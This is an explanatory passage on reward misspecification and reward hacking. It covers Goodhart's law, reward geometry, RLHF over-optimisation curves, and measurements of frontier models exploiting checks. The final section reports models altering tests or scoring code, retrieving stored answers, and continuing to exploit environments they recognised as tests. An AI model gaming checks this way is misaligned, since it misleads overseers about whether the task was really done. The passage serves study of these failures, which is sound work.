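The second check is easy to do by hand. Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking place. Almost anyone would prefer the second. One of the rewards comes from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. For a trip of 1 km at 60 km/h, it gives:

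| Feature | Weight | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in metres | 1 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed gained in km/h | 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Collision damage, from 0 to 1 | −0.00002 | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of car on the sidewalk | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of car in the other lane | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The crash scores 501 points more than staying parked. These totals ignore discounting, but discounting doesn't fix the reward. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, the crash still scores about 160.

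A perfect learner still wouldn't crash on purpose, since arriving is worth more. A crash ends the trip, so nearly the whole penalty is the lost points for the remaining distance. A car that crashes 10 metres from the destination loses 12 points, 10 for the missing distance and 2 for leaving the lane. The reward would matter most when the car has to choose between waiting and taking a risk.

The third check measures how much crash risk is acceptable under a reward. It takes the mix of successful trips and crashes that scores the same as staying parked and converts it into kilometres per crash. The most cautious of the nine rewards came from LeTS-Drive, on a 40-metre route. A successful trip scores −31, staying parked until time runs out scores −120, and a crash scores about −2,342. (The paper's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but its later figures follow from −2,342.) A success is therefore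 89 points better than staying parked and a crash is 2,222 points worse, so 25 successes make up for one crash, or about one crash per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. For the CARLA reward to demand even their standard, the penalty for a total wreck would have to be about 2 million instead of 0.00002. (One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

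Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties small. With a large penalty, a learner that drives badly at first may crash on every trip and correctly learn that it should stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest giving it a better starting policy, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to the true value as the driving improves.

Good weights can't fix a badly chosen feature. An obvious feature for progress is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway would average 0.5 on this feature, and so would one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

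### Rewards written by language models

Newer methods use a language model for the trial and error. The model reads a task description and usually the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. Another program trains a policy on each one, and the language model revises the reward functions based on the results.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods on simulated robots. Most searches ran five rounds of eight candidate rewards, so each trained 40 policies. Later rounds brought smaller gains. According to the paper, this is probably because most of the written rewards were weighted sums and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights.

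Each task comes with a reference reward that a person wrote. The language model never saw the code for this reward, but most of the methods used the reward to choose between candidates. A high reference score therefore shows that the search worked, but not necessarily that the robot did what people wanted.

To check this, two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained robots. They rated whether each robot had done the task and whether it had done so in the way they expected, which the paper calls naturalness. On two tasks in which a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the robots flailed frantically.

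Training sometimes produces strange solutions even when the reward is reasonable, so the researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies, so the fault is at least partly in the reference reward. For walking, that reward combines an upright posture, a speed near 1 metre per second and low effort, none of which requires the robot to put one foot in front of the other.

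In a more serious failure, a patient-care robot meant to scratch an itch on a patient's arm at one point pressed on the simulated arm with a force of over 3 kN. That is roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The robot's policy still scored well on the reference reward. That reward includes terms for contact force, but the total can be high even when the force is dangerous. The same policy scored poorly on a second reward in the benchmark, which represents the patient's preferences.

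The ratings are limited evidence because the two raters knew the purpose of the study, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They also agreed less about naturalness (a correlation of 0.54) than about whether the robot had done the task (0.83). On the humanoid tasks they had little to disagree about, since 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. The force on the patient's arm was measured, so it doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but whether an odd gait matters depends on what the designer wants the robot for.

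Some of the methods replace the reference reward with a model that watches the robot and scores it. On policies with high benchmark scores, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. The model is therefore least reliable at telling a good policy from a very good one, a distinction the search depends on once it has made some progress.

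The researchers also measured how far the written rewards were from the reference reward, ignoring differences that come only from potential-based shaping. Five rounds of revision generally didn't bring them closer, and being closer didn't predict a better score. The search found rewards that trained the robots well without recovering the one a person had written. This is compatible with Sorg and colleagues' finding that the best reward for a limited learner may differ from the true one, but it also means that the winning weights are not a reliable statement of what the task is for.

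A language model may also include a feature just because it sounds relevant. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which robot hands must open a pair of scissors. The language model added a reward for the scissors being open, and the robot held them slightly open and collected the reward at every step, much like the agent that kept returning to its checkpoint.

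Their remedy is to train policies on earlier tasks with many different weights, record which features affect success, and have the language model drop the others before it writes a new reward. They report that rewards written this way in a single attempt do about as well on new tasks as rewards that are revised repeatedly. The record covers only physical quantities from the earlier tasks, so it can help the model discard a misleading feature but can't supply one that those tasks never involved.

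## What happens as a proxy reward is optimised harder

Open scissors were a good sign of success until a robot earned reward for them. The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern with the more familiar version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

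### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart requires only that the proxy be an imperfect measure of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The players will be tall, but less exceptional at basketball than in height.

In the extremal kind, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, wind damage rises with measured wind speed, but an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The damage at its highest readings is then worse than one would expect from the lower readings.

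The causal kind occurs when an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Scores on two tests may be correlated partly because both depend on how good students are at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, students differ less in that skill, and one score becomes a poorer guide to the other.

The adversarial kind involves other people with their own goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

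Osei's cleaning robot could be an example of either of the last two kinds. If the robot is just the designer's tool, covering dirt is the causal kind, because it changes the sensor count without affecting deliveries. If the robot counts as an agent with its own goal, it resembles the cobra breeders. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same distinction for a teacher who alters grades.

### Disappointment without harm

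The regressional kind is easy to calculate. Suppose each candidate's proxy score is its true score plus an independent error, and the true score and the error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If a candidate has a proxy score of 4, its true score and its error add up to 4, and each has an expected value of 2 because they have the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the expected true score is half the proxy score for any candidate.

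The table shows the averages when you pick the candidate with the highest proxy score.

| Number of candidates | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The option with the highest proxy score has, on average, a true score below its proxy score, and stronger selection widens the gap. But the expected true score also keeps rising, so the only downside of stronger selection is the extra effort. More noise widens the gap further, but the expected true score still rises with selection. If the error had nine times the variance of the true score, the expected true score would be a tenth of the proxy score.

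The true score falls only if candidates with higher proxy scores have lower true scores on average. This can happen when the proxy's error is occasionally enormous. Suppose half the candidates are good, with a true score of +1, and half are bad, with a true score of −1. The table compares a normal error of variance 1 with an error from the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often.

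| Proxy score | Average true score, normal error | Average true score, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

To get a proxy score of 10, a good candidate needs an error of 9 and a bad one needs an error of 11. If errors follow a normal distribution, an error of 9 is nearly 500 million times as likely as an error of 11, so the candidate is almost certainly good. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely, and a very high score mostly reflects a very large error.

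El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of optimising a proxy harder depends critically on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how likely extreme errors are. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it is harmful.

In the Cauchy example, the average true score falls back towards 0, the average from picking at random, but not below it. It could fall further if the error tended to be largest where the true score was worst. This pattern of error is common in reinforcement learning because the agent's time is limited. For example, the CoastRunners boat couldn't circle the lagoon and finish the race at the same time.

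### Policies as points in a shape

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this competition for time into geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is then a weighted sum:

return = sum over all states and actions of (reward × discounted frequency)

The possible sets of frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. The corners are policies that never choose at random, and every other policy is a mixture of them. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions.

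A reward function is the direction in this space in which return rises fastest. Karwowski and colleagues compare two rewards by measuring the angle between their directions, after removing any part perpendicular to the shape. Changing the policy can't produce movement in a perpendicular direction, so that part can't affect how policies rank. The removed part consists exactly of the potential-based shaping rewards that Ng, Harada and Russell showed to be harmless. The angle is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

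A task with one state and three actions is small enough to work through by hand.

| | Action a | Action b | Action c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The shares of time spent on the three actions add up to 1, so the policies form a triangle. An agent that chooses at random spends a third of its time on each action and averages 3 points per step under both rewards. Subtracting this average leaves (−3, 2, 1) for the true reward and (−3, 1, 2) for the proxy. The angle between these two vectors is about 22 degrees.

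Starting from random choice, the agent raises its proxy return fastest by moving in the direction (−3, 1, 2). It does less of a and more of b and c, which raises both its proxy return and its true return. When the share of a reaches zero, the agent is on an edge of the triangle, with 4/9 of its time on b and 5/9 on c. After that, it can raise the proxy return only by replacing b with c, which increases the proxy return from 4.56 to 5 but reduces the true return from 4.44 to 4.

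The same thing can happen in larger tasks. Inside the shape, moving in the proxy's direction raises the true return whenever the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees. At a boundary the path has to bend, and moving in the new direction may lower the true return. A longer path meets more boundaries, and each new stretch raises the proxy by no more per unit of distance than the last. Karwowski and colleagues show that this makes a fall in the true return more likely as optimisation continues.

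The true return can fall along a boundary only if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to that boundary. In the triangle, the second angle is 11 degrees. A larger angle between the rewards doesn't guarantee a fall. If the true reward were 22 degrees from the proxy but on its other side, c would have a higher true return than b, and the true return would keep rising as the proxy was optimised harder.

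### The same Q-values, used more greedily

One of the two ways in which Karwowski and colleagues vary the strength of optimisation applies directly to a Q-learner. The agent knows the exact Q-values for the proxy and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α). When α is very large, it chooses almost at random. As α approaches zero, it becomes greedy. (The other method gives the agent a bonus for randomness and gradually shrinks it.) In the triangle example, the average rewards per step are:

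| α | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 3.78 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 4.40 | 4.16 |
| 1.2 | 4.65 | 4.26 |
| 0.5 | 4.88 | 4.12 |
| Near 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

The fit is perfect in every row, so the fall from 4.26 to 4.00 comes only from the agent acting more consistently on accurate Q-values. The greedy agent still does better than the random one.

The paper's example has two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. It has four non-random policies, so the polytope is a flat figure with four corners. Karwowski and colleagues drew three reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and trained on the other two as proxies with increasing pressure. With one proxy, the true return rose and then fell, because the path bent at the polytope's border and ended in a different corner.

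The paper attributes this fall to the angle between the rewards passing a critical threshold, yet it describes the proxy that caused the fall as the closer of the two to the true reward. Both statements could be right if the proxies lie on opposite sides of the true reward, since the threshold may differ between sides. Otherwise, the paper has probably swapped the labels.

### How often the true return fell

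To estimate how common the effect is, Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments on small simulated tasks. These included grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, grids with a cliff the agent could slip off, branching trees, and environments with up to 512 states and random transitions. They drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made a series of proxies by blending the two in different proportions.

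The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure counts falls of any size, and small ones were much more common than large ones. Falls tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger when the agent was more far-sighted. The number of states made no clear difference.

The 19.3% figure depends on how the rewards were generated, and people don't draw rewards at random. They try to avoid obvious mistakes, but they also leave out whole features, as Alice did with lava. In 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote faulty proxies by hand for nine settings. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) reports that they found reward hacking in five of the nine. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy kept rising, so a designer watching the proxy improve steadily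 might get little warning.

### Stopping early

If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, there is a safe place to stop. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the true return can't fall as long as each step satisfies

gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved ≥ sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction

In the triangle, the proxy's direction (−3, 1, 2) has length 3.74, so with θ = 22 degrees the right-hand side of the stopping condition is about 1.39. The gain per unit of distance is 3.74 on the first stretch but 0.71 along the edge, which is below 1.39, so the agent stops when it reaches the edge. Its true return is 4.44, compared with 4 if it had continued.

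Even if the proxy were exactly right, the rule would stop the agent at the same place, and the agent would earn 4.56 instead of 5. This is because the rule has to allow for every reward within the angle θ of the proxy, so it stops the agent as soon as any of those rewards would start to fall.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random environments to about 44% in the cliff grids. Half the runs in the random environments lost 0.1% or less, so a minority of runs accounted for nearly all of the loss there. Four experiments in five had no fall to prevent, so the rule often reduced the reward without any benefit. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

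The designer also has to know θ. If the true angle is larger than the value used, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may do as badly as it would with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expensive checks of the true reward, such as expert judgement. They also propose, but haven't tested, a variant in which the agent trains until it meets the stopping condition, gets a better estimate of the true reward, and then continues training.

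### Pairs of rewards that are always safe

A designer might prefer a proxy that never needs a stopping rule. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

Proxy(π) < Proxy(π′) and True(π) > True(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two earns more true reward.

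The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time and nothing else scores 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 40% of the time scores only 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because each reward divides the shape into parallel layers, with all the policies in a layer having the same return. If the layers of two rewards aren't parallel to each other, some small change in policy always raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

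The result still holds if you consider only policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Each restriction still allows policies to vary slightly in every direction.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues claimed that every true reward has a proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent or trivial, as long as at least two of the policies visit states and actions with different frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition, requiring that the policies' frequencies don't all lie on one line. A set of two policies shows why the original condition isn't enough. If the true reward ranks one higher, a proxy can rank them the same way, which makes it equivalent, reverse them, which makes it hackable, or rank them equally, which makes it trivial.

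### Hackable is not the same as harmful

The theorem relies on a very strict definition, under which a single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order counts against a proxy reward, even if no learner would ever move from one policy to the other. The theorem therefore does not show that every imperfect reward is dangerous.

Suppose the true reward for cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. This pair of reward functions is hackable, because switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5. But a robot that maximises the proxy cleans all three rooms, which is also the best policy under the true reward.

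Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from guaranteeing hacking. They also note that their definition treats both directions alike, so behaviour with a high true return and a low proxy return also makes a pair of reward functions hackable, even though a learner maximising the proxy is unlikely to find it. Their example is a dishwashing robot that might have solved climate change. They still recommend testing any policy trained on a learned reward before using it, because the reward itself offers no guarantee.

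*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a narrower definition of reward hacking. The proxy must be correlated with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving, and the trained policy must have a lower true return than the base policy.

This separates cases that the first definition groups together. In the triangle, the greedy policy earns 4 and random choice earns 3, so it isn't reward hacking, even though the true return fell from its peak. At the fork with a step penalty of −7, choosing a branch at random gives an average true return of −2.5 and the trained agent gets −11, so that is reward hacking. It happens even though the proxy and true rewards are perfectly correlated, since the proxy reward for each move is exactly 6 lower than the true reward.

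### When a wrong objective leads to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most documented reward hacking is harmless. They ask when it would be catastrophic, and study objectives that score only the outcome, not the actions that led to it.

They define a catastrophe as a result whose true value falls below some threshold between two reference points. The first is the true value achieved by a policy that knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, such as a robot with an untrained neural network that falls over, which is useless but safe. The second is the true value achieved by a highly capable agent maximising an unrelated reward, which might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

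The main theorem gives a lower limit on how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The designer has to identify an acceptable outcome, but that outcome may be unreachable, so the proxy also has to specify about 1/p alternatives.

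In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is worth either 1 (safe) or 0. If q is the share of outcomes that are safe and V is the required average value, then

D = V · log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

With one safe outcome in a thousand and V = 0.5, D is about 4 bits. If each outcome is reachable with a probability of one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. That would fit in half a megabyte, but a designer who supplies them through choices between two outcomes would have to make at least 4 million choices, because each conveys at most one bit.

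Marklund and colleagues consider an example with much larger numbers, a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. An outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, and specifying one might take terabytes. Specifying millions or billions of alternatives would therefore take an impossible amount of information.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one, whereas real preferences have far more structure. A second theorem assumes the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but still treats the groups as independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that 1/p could remain in the billions, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But D could be much smaller.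 If one group in a thousand were safe, a billion alternatives would require about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is still too much to collect through human choices, but not obviously too much to convey in some other way.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy, and that the true reward is independent of what is achievable. Its conclusion therefore concerns the limit of capability and doesn't give the level of capability at which the danger begins.

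With less capable agents, even a poor proxy can help. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximises the proxy but pays a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. They prove that, with any positive amount of information, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than those policies. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, holds only if some of these policies are better than others in the true environment, and it doesn't specify how strong the optimisation should be.

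*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) revises the reference points. The upper one is now the value if nobody deploys an agent, and the lower one is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as the world jumping between states at random. An agent whose result is closer to the lower point has undone more of what people had built or already enjoyed. If the two values are 100 and 10, a robot that breaks a vase and leaves the value at 98 has gone about 2% of the way down, while a robot that leaves it at 20 has gone about 89%.

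Bounds such as Singh and Yee's measure how far a policy falls short of the best one, so they don't show whether it only failed to help or did serious harm. Osei's robot delivered none of the dirt it could have, but measured by dirt delivered, the room was no worse off than it would have been with no robot.

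## The same fault in language models trained by reinforcement

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time, drawing each at random according to probabilities it computes. The model is therefore a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next word as the action. Developers can train it by reinforcement without estimating Q-values. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that the main approach is policy gradient, which samples answers, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score above average. Some versions also estimate values, but only to judge whether an answer did better than expected.

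The Q-learner's fitting problems therefore don't carry over directly. Delusional bias, for instance, came from taking the highest estimate in each next state, which policy gradient doesn't do. The reward fault does carry over, because training still raises whatever score the developers supply. For a single decision with a perfect fit, the earlier bound on the loss is 2δ, where δ is the largest gap between the score and the true reward. But δ can be very large for answers unlike any the developers have looked at.

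### Training from human feedback

For many tasks nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers learn a reward from people's choices, as with the pairs of clips. Here people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict those choices. The developers then train the language model to raise that score, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

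average score − λ × KL(trained model, starting model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of (new probability ÷ starting probability). If the trained model always gave an answer that it used to give 2% of the time, the KL would be log 50, or about 3.9. The penalty keeps the language model's answers close to the kind that people compared, where the reward model is most reliable.

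In a language model trained by reinforcement, the feature fault is in the reward model. Suppose an answer with a genuine source has a true reward of 1, one with an invented source 0, and one with no source 0.5. The reward model can't check whether a source exists. If 90% of the sources in its training data were genuine, it might give every answer with a source a score of 0.9. When the language model has no genuine source to give, an answer with an invented source then scores 0.9 and an answer without a source scores 0.5, although their true rewards are 0 and 0.5. As the language model invents more sources, the share of genuine ones falls, but the score stays at 0.9.

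This is state aliasing in the reward instead of the features. Pac-Man's features gave him no way to treat scared and dangerous ghosts differently. A language model may be able to distinguish a recalled source from an invented one, but it isn't rewarded for acting on the difference. Osei's cleaning robot had the same problem, because its network could detect dirt under a rug but its sensor couldn't. A more capable language model wouldn't fix this, though a better reward model might.

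### A reward that looks predictive at first

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, works out what the penalised objective leads to. The best trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. In Gans's example, a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptance rate | Score |
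|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% true acceptance and 40% an irrelevant quality that C has in abundance. Someone who checked it on the starting model's answers would find a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptance. Gans compares the starting model, which has an average acceptance rate of 0.743, with the limit of no penalty, where it is 0.4. The same formula gives the values in between:

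| λ | Share of answer C | Average score | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces B with A, which improves both columns. Once B is almost gone, the only way to raise the score further is to replace A with C. That raises the score by at most 0.02 and lowers acceptance by 0.5.

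Best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several samples instead of training the model, has the same weakness. C appears in about 87% of batches of 100 samples, and it is picked whenever it appears.

### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring this effect in real models would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

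The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the starting model, they fitted one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so you can convert distances on the curve to numbers of samples. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best of 6 answers gains about 0.75, the best of 150 gains 1, the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75 again, and the best of 24 million is no better than a single random answer. The second curve declines more slowly after its peak, with the gain reaching zero at 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice the peak's distance for best-of-n.

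Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The curve also fit the new data.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and didn't improve the score at any given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this may depend heavily on the training settings.

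They attribute most of the decline to the extremal kind of Goodhart's law. If longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the language model then writes answers far longer than any in the comparisons. Collecting fresh comparisons of the new answers should help. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting the training into k rounds and training a new reward model for each round adds β·d·log k to the final gold score.

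The gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. People sometimes choose an answer that merely looks right, and the experiment doesn't capture this gap between what they choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned against extrapolating the curves to models that could.

### What later work added

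Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true reward. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

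Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons and a KL of at most K, the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

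where p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only like √(2 log N). Moving further from the starting model than the data support therefore brings no extra gain, and the risk of over-optimisation grows.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled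 answers, and left tests with human judges and actual policy training to future work.

### Errors that help

A wrong score can also speed up training. Shang and colleagues analyse a simplified policy that chooses among complete answers to a single prompt. Each answer has a logit, a number that the policy converts into a probability. If the answers have unrelated features, each logit changes at the rate

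probability × (reward − average reward)

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.0162, and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, nearly 18 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost all the time and then hardly changes, because an answer it almost never samples has almost no influence on its updates.

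If the mediocre answer is mistakenly given a reward of −1, the average reward falls to −0.98. The best answer's logit then rises at a rate of 0.020 while the mediocre answer's falls slightly, so the policy moves toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A greedy Q-learner with exact estimates would gain nothing from the mistake, because it would choose the best answer immediately. Whether an error helps depends on the learner, as with Sorg and colleagues' tuned rewards.

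Shang and colleagues class other errors as benign, including errors on answers that the starting model rarely gives. Gans's answer C starts at only 2% and still takes over. The two results are compatible because Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed length of training, while Gans considers the end point of optimisation with hardly any penalty. The starting probability that the guarantee allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

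Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, treating another reward model as the true reward. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks two answers correctly. This measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better when it ignored the ranking errors that are harmless according to their theory. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so neither version is a reliable way to choose a reward model.

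In another experiment, a model was trained to satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb, in each answer. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could end up learning only that one with half points, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including one pair of unequal difficulty that the model learned only with half points.

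### Reward hacking in recent models

For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with automatic checks. These are proxies too, because tests cover only some of what a program should do. Several groups have measured how often models exploit such checks.

The evaluation non-profit METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). On HCAST, a broad set of software and research tasks, o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so in about 30% of runs, and on one task it eventually did so in every run. The models METR tested changed the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing answer that the scorer used for checking. Beforehand, METR had tried the tasks on people and AI agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. METR suggests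 that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, but the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports lower rates for agents that use tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while GPT-4o used one in 0.9% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially in the harder versions.

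*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every model it tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, even though the researchers had hardened the environment. The researchers had been looking for hard programming tasks, so this result is weak evidence of how often models cheat on ordinary ones. Some models identified the environment as a test and kept exploiting it.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking indirectly. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to a whole operating system kernel. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, but not the tests that check the features in combination. All the leading agents passed nearly all of the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, but an honest programmer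 who got each feature working and then failed to combine them would produce the same gap. Smaller models are presumably also worse at combining features.

### The July 2026 incident

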